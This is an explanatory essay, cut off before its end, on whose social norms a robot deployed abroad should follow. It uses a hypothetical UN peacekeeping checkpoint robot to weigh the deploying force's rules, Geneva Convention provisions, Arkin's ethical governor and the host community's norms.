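# Whose Social Norms a Robot Should Follow When It Is Deployed in a Foreign Culture

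## What the question is and where it arises

A social norm is a community's shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given situation, backed by approval and disapproval. Robots, drones and other AI systems that work among people have to deal with such norms, and a machine sent abroad already has norms from elsewhere built in. Its designers may have included them deliberately, as rules, or accidentally, through its training data. The question is whose norms it should follow in the new place. The main candidates are the rules of the deploying force (the state or organisation that sends the machine and answers for it), the norms of the host community (the people who live where it operates), and the host community's norms limited by human rights. The choice matters most in peacekeeping, where the deploying force is armed and local people cannot easily avoid it.

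### A robot at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a United Nations mission puts a ground robot at the entrance to a market town. The robot is about as tall as a person, runs on wheels, and has cameras, a loudspeaker and an arm. It carries no weapon, but a section of soldiers with rifles stands thirty metres behind it. It must stop people on the road, address them, search their bags and judge who is dangerous. On market days several hundred people pass it before nine in the morning.

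The company that built the robot is on another continent and tested it on its own staff. With the factory settings, the robot speaks to whoever is nearest, looks that person in the face, treats every adult alike and raises an alarm when someone keeps walking after an order to stop. The country that lent the soldiers to the UN (a troop-contributing country, in UN terms) has its own drill, which is to halt people at a distance, keep their hands in view, have every bag opened and allow no conversation. UN headquarters wants searches that respect human rights, equal treatment of men and women, and a way for people to complain. The host state, meaning the government of the country where the mission operates, wants the robot to check identity papers and to look hardest at one group that the government suspects of backing the rebels.

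Local people disagree among themselves too. The farming families of the town expect a stranger to greet the eldest person in a party first, and would feel that a machine insulted the whole household if it opened a woman's bag in front of men. The herders who come through each dry season routinely carry knives and long sticks, and find it humiliating to hand them over. The traders mostly want to reach their stalls early. Some of the younger women in the town would rather deal with the robot themselves than be let through on a male relative's word.

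No setting satisfies all of these people. Greeting the eldest first delays the traders. Searching everybody offends the farmers, while searching only men leaves a gap that an armed group would soon find. Telling the engineers to make the robot "culturally sensitive" does not help until somebody has decided whose culture that means and who speaks for it.

### What counts as a norm

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm in a way that engineers can use. They define it as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it ("prevalence") and demand that others follow it too ("normative demand"). They leave punishment out of the definition because a community may have a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce. A visitor is still most likely to notice the demand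 through people's approval and disapproval.

A norm differs from a personal preference or a collective habit because people demand it of each other. Malle and colleagues give the example of putting milk in coffee, which many people do but do not demand of each other. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do expect it of each other. Suppose that at the checkpoint most traders walk on the shady side of the road, and most young men step back to let an old man go first. A camera would record two similar regularities, but only one is a norm, and the robot cannot tell from the regularities alone which one it may disturb without giving offence.

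Unlike a norm, a law binds because someone with the authority to make laws made it, whether or not anyone in the town agrees with it or has heard of it. The host state may require everyone to carry papers in a district where hardly anyone has any. Whom to greet first, on the other hand, is a norm that no legislature has voted on. Malle and colleagues treat fairness, freedom and dignity as values because they cover many actions across many situations, whereas a norm is an instruction for a particular situation. The farmers and UN headquarters may therefore both value dignity and still disagree about the woman's bag.

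Norms also tend to be specific to one setting. In early studies, Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. A list of good manners for a market would therefore probably be a poor guide to behaviour on the road outside. People also agreed on some norms much more than others. Among the eight leading norms in a scene, prevalence ranged from 94 per cent for the first to 21 per cent for the eighth.

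Malle and colleagues suggest writing a norm as a relation between an action *A* and a context *C*, with a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the demand. On this scale, 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 required. A confidence interval around the number can show how much the community agrees. When norms conflict, the robot looks for the action that does the least damage, treating it as worse to violate a strong norm than a weak one.

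This scheme is sensible for a single community, but it is a problem at the checkpoint, where there are two. Suppose opening a woman's bag in front of men scores 0.05 under the farmers' norms and 0.95 under the soldiers' drill (both numbers are invented). The average is 0.5, which in this notation means that the robot may do as it likes, a view that nobody on that road holds. Somebody has to choose a community, or rank the communities, before any scores are averaged.

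Designers have usually made a provisional choice of norms before the robot is deployed. Malle and colleagues accept that observation alone will seldom reveal how prevalent a norm is, so the designer has to supply a starting value, which the robot then corrects by watching people and asking them questions. At first, the robot therefore relies on a guess about local norms, which will tend to reflect the designers' own norms if nobody has consulted local people.

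### Culture and nationality

Culture here means the norms, meanings and practices that members of a group learn from one another and largely share. Nationality is a legal tie to a state. A robot with one setting per country would confuse the two, which could be dangerous where peacekeepers work.

A setting for "Sudan" or "South Sudan" norms would be useless at a checkpoint between the Ngok Dinka and the Misseriya in Abyei, an area that both countries claim. The Ngok Dinka are settled there, and the Misseriya bring their herds through it. The United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025) describes how the UN force in Abyei supports conferences between the two communities before and after the seasonal migration. Neither community is of one mind, and both change over time. Women's share of participation in the conferences rose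 from 19 per cent in November 2023 to 41 per cent in May 2025, so who spoke for these communities changed within eighteen months, partly because the UN force had worked to include more women.

The visitors may also come from different cultures. A photograph in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) shows Pakistani peacekeepers on patrol in Abyei. At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*, in August 2026, Morocco's delegate spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and said that its members contribute the vast majority of UN peacekeepers. A robot from one continent, working under an officer from a second among people on a third, would be a more typical case than Western soldiers in a non-Western town. The officer may find the robot's manners as odd as the local people do.

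### Norms for acting and norms for interpreting

The checkpoint robot needs norms for acting and norms for interpreting. Norms for acting govern what it does, such as whom it greets, how close it comes and whether it opens a bag. It uses norms for interpreting to judge whether other people's behaviour is ordinary, rude or threatening.

Engineers can teach a robot to behave politely by local norms without teaching it to interpret local people's behaviour. For example, a robot might give a perfect local greeting to a herder, who answers it, keeps his eyes on the ground out of respect, and walks right up to the machine because his community considers it rude to talk from a distance. The robot then reports to the soldiers that a man with a knife ignored an order to stop and avoided the camera. In *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations*, the Mongolian defence scholar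 Tuvdendarjaa warns of this kind of error on a larger scale, where training data that do not represent the local population could lead a system to misclassify whole groups as threats.

The case for local norms is also stronger for interpreting people's behavior than for deciding how the robot should act. A force can have respectable reasons to refuse to act on a local norm, for instance one that would have it treat women as unable to answer for themselves. Reasons to read a gesture by foreign norms are harder to find, since what the herder means by looking down depends on what people around him mean by it. The exception is an attacker who uses local courtesies to hide his intent.

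### Peacekeeping and its three principles

The UN has no army of its own. The Security Council authorises a mission and gives it a mandate, which sets out its tasks, and member states lend the troops and police. A status-of-forces agreement fixes the mission's legal position in the host country. The UN has deployed 71 peacekeeping operations since 1948, according to the General Assembly president at the August meeting. In October 2025, according to the United Nations report that describes Abyei, more than 61,000 peacekeepers from 117 states were serving in 11 missions. The number has since fallen. *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* (2026), from the Institute for Security Studies, describes a funding crisis that has sent thousands of them home.

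The United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026) restates the three principles that govern peacekeeping. A mission must have the consent of the parties, be impartial, and use force only in self-defence or in defence of a mandate that the Security Council has authorised. A force's rules of engagement turn that last principle into orders about when and how its members may use force.

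The principles of consent, impartiality and limited force all bear on the robot. Consent must come from the parties to the conflict, above all the host government, and nobody has asked the herders. Impartiality means holding the parties to the same standard, but a robot that greets everyone in the farmers' way may seem to the herders to side with the farmers. Before using force, the soldiers may have only a few seconds to decide whether they are defending themselves, and some of the information they have then comes from the robot.

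Human peacekeepers face a similar difficulty, and they already have a duty to respect local customs. The United Nations committee wants them to have good courses on local culture and norms, taught by a member of the local community where appropriate.

### What missions use today

No public record shows an autonomous ground robot policing civilians in a UN mission. The committee's March 2026 report covers checkpoints, cameras, translation technology and drones, but does not mention ground robots. On AI, the committee only asked the UN Secretariat to "explore and report" on its potential use for the safety of personnel, including the risks and opportunities. A secret trial is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

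The machines that missions do use mostly fly or process data. Tuvdendarjaa reports that UN police in the Democratic Republic of the Congo examined the inaccessible site of an alleged massacre with drones, which could survey up to 12 hectares in 15 minutes. The UN mission there also runs a platform called SAGE, which combines maps, social media feeds and sensor data to identify places where violence may break out. Peacekeepers use AI only for support, such as data analysis, prediction and logistics. Tuvdendarjaa found no unified, binding UN policy on AI in peacekeeping, and no public confirmation that many missions use AI at all.

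Cargo drones are a newer addition, and the UN Secretariat is studying drones that would carry medical supplies. The committee insisted that the host state must authorise any use of drones. Challenges Forum's *Effective Use of New Technologies* suggests that drones could also patrol long borders and ceasefire lines. It also warns that the dominance of a few AI platforms could bias both the data and the reasoning, which is the problem of designers' norms on a global scale.

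Outside the missions themselves, some UN agencies already require civilians to deal with a machine to get something they need. OpenCanada, a magazine on foreign affairs, describes biometric scans that vulnerable people must accept to receive cash aid. Although a scanner is quite different from a robot that searches bags, the people being scanned did not choose the terms and are in no position to refuse them, and the same would be true of people who meet the robot on the road into the market town.

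### The position in late 2026

UN peace missions are under growing pressure to use more technology. In 2024 member states asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to review all forms of peace operations. The Institute for Security Studies counts 15 priorities and 47 recommendations in the resulting report, which is dated 22 July 2026. Guterres presented it to the General Assembly on 26 August and called for missions to close their "technology and capability gaps". How missions do this will affect how local people see them. *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), a background paper from the period of the review, predicts that new technologies will become central to the legitimacy and trust missions hope to have. It also criticises an earlier UN expert panel for listing opportunities while largely ignoring the political and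 administrative work needed to realise them.

On 24 November the Security Council debated conflict resolution amid rapid technological change, with AI and drones prominent. A new informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security had first met six days earlier, according to Global Issues. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Council humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions. He also said that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems. At the checkpoint, that would extend accountability to the robot's makers, whom the status-of-forces agreement was never designed to cover.

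Three days before the debate, about 100 states had failed in Geneva to secure negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes it to Russia. Government experts will instead draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

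Even a treaty banning every autonomous weapon would have left most of the checkpoint problem unsolved, including how the robot should address the herder and what it should tell the soldiers when he keeps walking. The Geneva talks concern systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The checkpoint robot greets, searches and reports, and the soldiers thirty metres back decide whether to shoot.

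## The rules that foreign soldiers already follow

The simplest answer is to give the checkpoint robot the same rules that the foreign soldiers already follow. International law, above all the Geneva Conventions, binds the states that sent the soldiers, and the soldiers' orders and rules of engagement apply that law to a particular place. On this view, the robot would treat farmers and herders as a well-disciplined soldier would, and nobody would have to program it with local customs.

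### The case for the deploying force's rules

The argument begins with accountability. Article 29 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, the treaty that protects civilians in wartime, makes each side responsible for how its agents treat the civilians in its hands, whatever blame also falls on individuals. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry, concludes that accountability and liability cannot pass to machines. If the force has to answer for everything the robot does, it seems fair that the force, rather than a council of elders, should decide what the robot does.

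A single standard also makes a robot's behaviour predictable. Troops from several countries may have to work beside the same robot, and they would struggle if its behaviour changed from village to village. Uniform rules also guard against favouritism. *The Handbook of International Humanitarian Law* sets out the principle that the law of armed conflict applies equally to all parties, whoever started the war. Giving a robot one set of rules for everybody looks like a natural extension of that principle.

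Finally, states have written down their laws, but most communities have not done the same for their customs. An engineer can program a robot from a written law, and a lawyer can check the program against it. No document contains the farmers' rule about greeting the eldest person first, and two farmers might well explain it differently.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, adds that robots might follow the written rules better than soldiers do. A robot does not get angry, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can wait when it is unsure who is in front of it. Arkin cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and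 respect. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

These figures are a good reason to enforce the rules but a weaker reason to think the rules are enough, because 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of Marines in the same report said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training.

Accountability does not settle what the rules should be either. A haulage company is accountable for its lorries wherever they go, but its drivers still follow local traffic rules, such as keeping to the left in Kenya. In a UN mission, it is not even clear who is accountable. Jha (2024), in *International Humanitarian Law in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations*, explains that troop-contributing countries never give the UN full command of their soldiers. The force commander has no power to discipline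 them, and their own governments rarely act once the soldiers are home.

The drill makes a robot predictable to soldiers who have practised it, but a herder who has never seen the drill can better predict a robot that greets him and keeps its distance in the way he is used to. The drill may also change when one country's battalion replaces another's, while the herders' customs stay much the same.

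### Where those rules refer to local custom

Several of the written rules require foreign forces to respect local law or custom, so the contrast between written law and unwritten custom does not hold.

| Text | Wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), Article 27 | "Protected persons are entitled, in all circumstances, to respect" for, among other things, "their manners and customs" | International armed conflict, including occupation |
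| Hague Regulations (1907), Article 43 | The occupier must restore public order "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country" | Occupation only |
| UN Ten Rules (code of personal conduct for peacekeepers), rule 2 | Respect the host country's law and "their local culture, traditions, customs and practices" | UN peacekeeping, including missions that have the host state's consent |
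| UN model status-of-forces agreement (1990), paragraph 6 | The operation and its members "shall respect all local laws and regulations" | UN missions whose agreement with the host state includes the clause |

Article 27 is the broadest of the four. On the usual reading, "manners" are a person's everyday ways of behaving and "customs" are the usages of a society. The drafters remembered recent occupiers who had tried to stamp out whole cultures. The article also protects people's honour, family rights and religion, forbids insults and exposure to "public curiosity", and rules out adverse distinctions based on race, religion or political opinion. Its last paragraph, which the 1949 conference added at the suggestion of the United States, allows control and security measures that the war makes necessary. An army may therefore search a bag, but it has to consider local custom when deciding how.

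However, Article 27 probably does not bind the mission at the checkpoint in the market town, because the government has agreed to the mission and is fighting rebels from its own population. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) describes the convention as the cornerstone of civilian protection in international armed conflict and occupation. Where there is no armed conflict, the convention's protections for civilians do not apply, although human rights law does (Just Security, *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*).

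The second *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977) covers internal conflicts of this kind. Its Article 4 protects people's person, honour, convictions and religious practices but does not mention manners and customs. The ICRC says the duty to treat people humanely applies in both kinds of conflict, but on its own this duty gives little guidance on whom to greet first.

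Article 43 is narrower still. It applies where a hostile army has actually taken control of territory, so it does not cover a mission that has the host state's consent. It also protects laws rather than customs. The authentic French text is somewhat wider than the English because it refers to public order and public *life* instead of "public order and safety", which gives an occupier more reason to leave ordinary social habits alone.

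That leaves the Ten Rules and the status-of-forces agreement, which carry less weight than a Geneva Convention but are meant for missions like this one. Jha stresses that UN personnel must obey local laws and respect social, cultural and religious norms despite their privileges and immunities. An officer would therefore be misreading the mission's rules by citing them as a reason for the robot to ignore the farmers' customs.

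The model agreement mentions only "laws and regulations", so a robot that complies with it may have to turn back herders who have no identity papers. Rule 2 of the Ten Rules covers both law and custom without ranking them, so a soldier can't use it to decide which to follow when they conflict. Rule 5 adds respect for the human rights of all, which can conflict with either law or custom.

A mission's legal position can also change while the robot is working. A 1999 bulletin from the UN Secretary-General applies the basic rules of humanitarian law to UN forces while they are actively engaged as combatants. Jha goes further and argues that a mission could become a party to the conflict by sharing intelligence for a government's military operations, citing the UN mission in Mali, which shared intelligence with French forces. The checkpoint robot records faces, routes and knives all day. Even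 if nobody at the checkpoint had fired a shot, the mission could become a party to the conflict if it passed those records to the host army for use against the rebels.

One objection to using this body of law as a standard is that it is not neutral. Burra (2026) argues in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* that the convention's rules on occupation were an important advance but carried forward exclusions from colonial ideas of sovereignty. He writes from the perspective of Third World Approaches to International Law, a school that studies how empire shaped the law. Every state has since ratified the Geneva Conventions, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as foreign rules, but ratification by governments does not show that the herders would recognise the law as theirs.

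### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin has gone further than most in turning these rules into software. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an "ethical governor", a component that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor does not choose the robot's goals. It examines each lethal action that the control software proposes, and either lets it through or stops it, in these steps:

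1. The control software proposes an action, such as firing at a group of soldiers.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission information into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
3. It checks that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need, that someone has assumed responsibility, and that it has identified the target with enough certainty.
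4. It compares the statements with every active prohibition from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the action.
5. If there is no violation, it checks whether at least one rule of engagement *requires* the robot to fire. Without such an obligation, the robot holds its fire.
6. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to hit the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.
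7. When the governor blocks an action, it reports the reason to the planning software and the human commander.

Arkin and colleagues write *P* for the set of all possible responses and *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub> for the set of lethal responses that break a constraint. The governor must keep every actual response ρ outside *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub>. If the control software generates a response in that set, the governor replaces it with a permissible response or the null response ø, which means doing nothing.

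Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype in simulation. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The control software generates a command to fire. The governor blocks the attack because its rules prohibit attacking targets near cultural landmarks and classify the cemetery as one. It also shows the commander the reason.

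Most people would approve of the result, but it depended on the cemetery being a cultural landmark. The prohibition applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near such a landmark, whether or not anyone is mourning. If the family had held the funeral in a courtyard that was not on the list of landmarks, this prohibition would not have stopped the attack, however strongly local people felt about violence at a burial.

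Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his group's prototype encoded only the laws of war and rules of engagement relevant to narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He would restrict such systems to high-intensity combat between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. The group did not intend to field the prototype, and the project ended around 2010. A busy peacekeeping checkpoint is much closer to counter-insurgency than to the combat Arkin had in mind.

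A companion component, the "ethical adaptor", lets the robot react to its own mistakes. It keeps a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they say the robot feels nothing. The number rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted, and as it rises the adaptor switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated attack, two noncombatants died and a building was heavily damaged, raising the number to 57.75 out of a maximum of 100 (the weights were arbitrary placeholders). Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise the number, but the design gives the people the robot harmed, and their neighbours, no way to do the same.

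### What the constraints leave open at the checkpoint

The governor as built would have no effect at the checkpoint, because it examines only lethal actions and the robot there is unarmed. Arkin believes the architecture would extend to other kinds of behaviour, so suppose engineers extended it to everything the robot does and gave it Article 27 and the Ten Rules as constraints. Three ordinary situations show how well those constraints would guide the robot.

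The robot has to speak to people, and Article 27 forbids insults. An engineer can easily write a rule that blocks insults, but the governor then has to determine whether a given utterance is one. Neither the convention nor the rules of engagement specifies this, so the information has to come from the community. An order from a loudspeaker might be normal to a trader in a hurry and humiliating to an old man in front of his sons.

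Searches raise the same problem with higher stakes. Article 97 of the Fourth Geneva Convention provides that only a woman may search a woman internee. That rule covers people in internment, not people on their way to market, and its drafters assumed that the searcher would be a man or a woman. If the robot's arm opens a woman's bag while a male soldier watches the video, it is unclear whether the machine or the soldier has searched her. The farmers may well think it was the soldier. The robot also records the search, which a soldier looking into the bag in person would not do, and the footage could be posted online. Article 27 forbids exposing people to public curiosity, and Just Security quotes the ICRC's 2025 commentary as requiring due diligence to prevent such exposure on social media.

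In the third situation, a man runs from the checkpoint into a family compound and the section commander wants to send the robot after him. The host state's law may require a warrant, and respecting that law would mean waiting for one. Local custom may require a visitor to call out at the gate and wait for the head of the household, or may bar male strangers from the women's part of the house. The rules of engagement are unlikely to settle whether that bar applies to a robot.

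Someone could add the missing rules. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend designing military robots with core rules of engagement and the principles of humanitarian law built in, and with an open architecture that lets commanders add rules for a particular mission. Arkin's design similarly separates constraints from the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement from mission-specific constraints. A commander could use mission-specific constraints to forbid male soldiers to watch the video when the robot searches a woman.

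Arkin's later work suggests that the software could enforce such rules. His group adapted the governor for health care, replacing the laws of war with occupational therapy guides. This version is meant to improve relationships between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The governor can therefore enforce norms from almost any source, but someone still has to choose which norms to load. Arkin told Weng that the hard part was recognising when a person's dignity was suffering. The checkpoint robot would have to do this with strangers from several communities, rather than with two people in one room as in Arkin's work.

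Extra rules also create a problem that mostly doesn't arise in Arkin's combat scenarios. In his design, every added prohibition restrains the robot further, and if nothing is permissible the robot does nothing. That is usually safe when the alternative is to fire a missile, but not at the checkpoint. Suppose the drill requires the robot to open every bag, local custom forbids it to open a woman's bag while men are watching, and no female soldier is on duty. If the robot waits, the woman misses the market, and if it lets her through, the search has a gap. Either choice puts one community's interests or one set of rules ahead of another, and having the robot do nothing only makes it harder to see that somebody made that choice.

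### Whose duty it is when a machine does the work

As the texts are worded, the duty to respect customs mostly still applies when a robot replaces the soldier, even though a robot cannot owe anybody respect. Article 27 describes what civilians are entitled to, without requiring that a human be the one who treats them properly, and Article 29 places the responsibility on the party to the conflict. The model status-of-forces agreement binds the operation as well as its members, and the robot is part of the operation's equipment. Only the Ten Rules are addressed to the individual soldier, and the natural reading is that a soldier who may not insult an elder may not use a machine to do it either.

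Existing law covers new technology in general. Just Security cites the International Court of Justice, which held in its opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". According to the ICRC's 2025 commentary, vehicles that evacuate wounded civilians can likewise qualify for protection whether or not a person drives them. A force that sends a robot to do a soldier's work should expect the soldier's obligations to still apply.

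Deciding which person is accountable is harder. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal explain that a commander is criminally responsible for subordinates only if he was materially able to prevent or punish what they did, and when a robot makes a mistake, it may be that nobody intended harm. A supervisor may even prefer not to intervene, because he is easier to blame for a failed intervention than for inaction. The manufacturer may escape liability if the robot met the buyer's conditions at the time of the order. If the purchase contract does not mention local customs, the manufacturer can reasonably say that it delivered what the buyer wanted.

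Most of the checkpoint cases involve no crime. If a robot shames a woman in front of her neighbours, probably no one has committed an offence under the laws of war, even if the town talks about it for years. The likely remedies are military discipline, which the troop-contributing country controls, and any claims procedure in the status-of-forces agreement. Discipline works badly even when a soldier has misbehaved, and in these cases the soldier may only have left the robot switched on.

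Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend settling command responsibility before every deployment. Arkin's algorithm similarly requires someone to assume responsibility before the governor evaluates whether to fire. For the checkpoint robot, this would mean naming an officer who answers for its manners as well as its safety. That officer would be responsible for meeting a duty to respect local customs, which would require more guidance than the law and the rules of engagement provide.

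## The argument for following the host community's norms

The officer who answers for the robot's manners could look for the missing guidance among the people who use the road. The second answer to the question of whose norms a robot should follow is that it should follow theirs. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge a machine that acts among them by their own norms.
2. A machine that breaks those norms harms people and loses their cooperation.
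3. Visitors have no standing to change the norms of a community they are visiting.
4. Visitors can find out what the norms are.
5. So the machine should follow the host community's norms.

Roboticists and engineers have mostly argued for the first, second and fourth premises, while the third comes from political philosophy. Even if all four are true, they do not quite prove the conclusion, because there may be a stronger reason for the robot to do something else.

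### What a rude robot costs

Wallach and Allen (2009) made an early version of the argument in *Moral machines*. They described the software of the time as "ethically blind" and argued that robots with social tasks need some ability to learn local norms. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, finds that artificial agents, including military robots, still fundamentally lack social and moral competence.

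Malle gave a blunter answer in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). To people who ask whose norms a robot should learn, he replied "obviously, the norms of its community", just as for a newborn child. The comparison does not fit the checkpoint robot very well, because a newborn has no other community. The robot arrives with a manufacturer and a section of soldiers, and it leaves when the mission ends, so one could argue that its community is the battalion.

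The first premise avoids this difficulty because it concerns the people who judge the robot, regardless of which community the robot belongs to. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) warns that conduct people find appropriate in one place may seem "rude and imposing" in another. The checklist's team came entirely from North America and Europe and had not yet discussed it with an expert who had a global south perspective, so the paper has the least evidence about the kind of country where peacekeepers usually serve.

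The most detailed guidance is in *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published in 2019. Its committee on norms also expects communities to apply their norms to machines, but with exceptions. For example, people expect a robot worker, unlike a human one, to work without regular breaks. The first premise therefore needs a small correction to say that people judge a machine by their norms for machines, which may differ from their norms for soldiers. A farmer might insist that the robot greet his father first but not care where it points its cameras while doing so.

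Malle's account of what norms are for supports the second premise. People use norms to decide what to do, to predict what others will do, and to work out whose job something is. If a trader at a checkpoint cannot tell whether the robot's raised arm means "stop" or "come forward", he may hesitate, and soldiers there watch people who hesitate. Smaller mistakes can offend without endangering anyone. In the IEEE document's examples, a thumbs-up is an insult in some countries, and small talk seems friendly in some communities and insincere in others.

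None of these works measures how much cooperation a rude robot loses, but even a modest loss could matter to a mission. Herders who feel humiliated can walk around the checkpoint, and the soldiers would then learn nothing from them about armed men further up the road.

### Who may change a community's norms

In *The Moral Standing of States*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that the state is the arena in which people determine their own future, and that foreign armies must stay out of it. When critics accused him of defending states for their own sake, he replied that his subject was the political community that underlies the state.

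Applying Walzer's argument to a greeting on a road takes two further steps. First, a mission that has the host state's consent is not an invading army, so the argument also needs the premise that a state can consent to peacekeepers without consenting to their manners. That seems right, since a government that wants help against rebels has not asked foreigners to reform how young people treat their elders. The second step is harder, because Walzer has a whole country's political community in mind, while the farmers and the herders are two communities inside one country. His argument may protect both of them from the visitors without protecting the herders from the farmers.

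Business ethicists have tried to specify when a local norm has authority. Wempe's *Four Design Criteria for any Future Contractarian Theory of Business Ethics* describes Donaldson and Dunfee's theory about companies whose home norms differ from those of the countries where they operate. In this theory, each community has a "moral free space" in which to set its own norms. A norm has authority there if a clear majority supports it and members can both leave the community ("exit") and speak up within it ("voice"). When two communities' norms conflict, more universal principles called hypernorms determine which prevail.

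Wempe objects that Donaldson and Dunfee derive this procedure from an imagined agreement that does not logically lead to it. The conditions are still useful tests, even if nobody has proved them. The farmers' rule about greeting the eldest first would probably pass. A rule that a male relative speaks for the younger women might fail if the women can neither object to it nor leave.

The third premise also has a gap, because a visitor can break a norm without trying to change it. A foreign doctor who shakes hands with everybody, for example, won't change the town's customs. The robot is different because several hundred people have to adapt to it every market morning to get through. The IEEE document points out that people learn norms partly by mirroring those around them, and raises the concern that machines could influence a culture at scale. In 2019 nobody knew whether long contact with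 culturally insensitive machines would alter how people treat each other. If it would, a force whose robot ignores local norms is also changing them, even if it doesn't mean to.

### Finding out what the norms are

*ACME* (2026), which presents a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians in several cultures, notes that people rarely document the rules for moving through shared space. The IEEE committee nevertheless thinks designers can identify the norms a community broadly observes.

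The committee advises designers to start with the norms of the specific community where the machine will work that bear on its task. It says designers should study these norms empirically, using several methods, and make sure the results represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. At the checkpoint, this would mean asking the younger women and the herders as well as the town's elders.

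The first list of norms will have gaps, and norms change, so the committee wants designers to keep updating it. A machine can compare what people do with what its norms predict, ask for guidance when it is too uncertain, take instruction, and respond to complaints. The committee wants these changes made openly, with designers consulting users and community representatives when they add norms or change their priority. In some cases, the machine might propose a change and a community panel would decide.

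Some of this advice assumes that the machine's users are the people it affects. A separate chapter, on machines that respond to emotion, recommends that they adapt to their users' norms and let users easily change some settings. The checkpoint robot's users are the soldiers. If it adapted to them, it would learn their drill, and the people it stops would have no access to the settings. To follow the IEEE advice, a mission would have to replace "users" with "the people the robot stops" throughout the text.

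The committee holds that human rights must limit which norms designers build in, although they are not enough to determine how a machine should behave in a particular community. Where local norms conflict with the designers' own principles, it expects the local norms to take precedence in many cases. It admits that some communities "may have to be persuaded" to accept machines that favour international law or humanitarian principles over racist or sexist practices. It suggests that this may need new democratic processes, but does not describe them in detail.

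"Persuaded" is hard to apply at the checkpoint. People who are being persuaded can refuse, and the committee does not explain what designers should do if a community does. With riflemen thirty metres behind the robot, the farmers may reasonably conclude that their answer will make no difference.

The document's weight is also open to question. The initiative behind it described itself as a community of more than 2,000 experts, according to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society, but the document gives its contributors' views and is not official IEEE policy. Malle co-chaired the committee on norms and Wallach sat on it, so the document's agreement with their earlier work is not independent support. The First Edition also lacked its planned chapter on autonomous weapons, which was not ready in time.

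More recent work suggests that a robot should not find out the local norms by itself. *NormAct* (2026) tested AI planners, the software that chooses a robot's actions, on eleven types of task in simulated scenes. The planners' compliance was low when they had no cues about the relevant norms, so designers cannot count on a planner to apply a norm that nobody has mentioned. The tasks were short and the norms were not culturally universal, so the result does not show how a planner would perform in the market town. The paper recommends involving affected communities and giving the robot a safe fallback for when it is unsure.

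People can supply what the planners lack. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose a way to teach norms to robots. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), a paper on calmer human-robot interaction, recommends co-design, in which the intended users help to design the robot. Malle suggested in 2015 that robots could be shown film and television that people had helped to label. Such footage probably includes very few herders at checkpoints, and foreigners may have filmed most of what exists. The fourth premise is plausible if people on the spot help to teach or design the robot, but rather doubtful if the robot is supposed to know the local norms when it arrives.

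### Seven troubles with norm-compliant robots

In 2023 the philosophers Coggins and Steinert listed seven problems with robots that follow social norms. They start from the idea that people follow norms because others expect them to, which does not make the norms good. Most of their examples come from offices and hospitals, but the problems also apply at the checkpoint. Three of them cast doubt on the fourth premise, three on the third, and one on the second.

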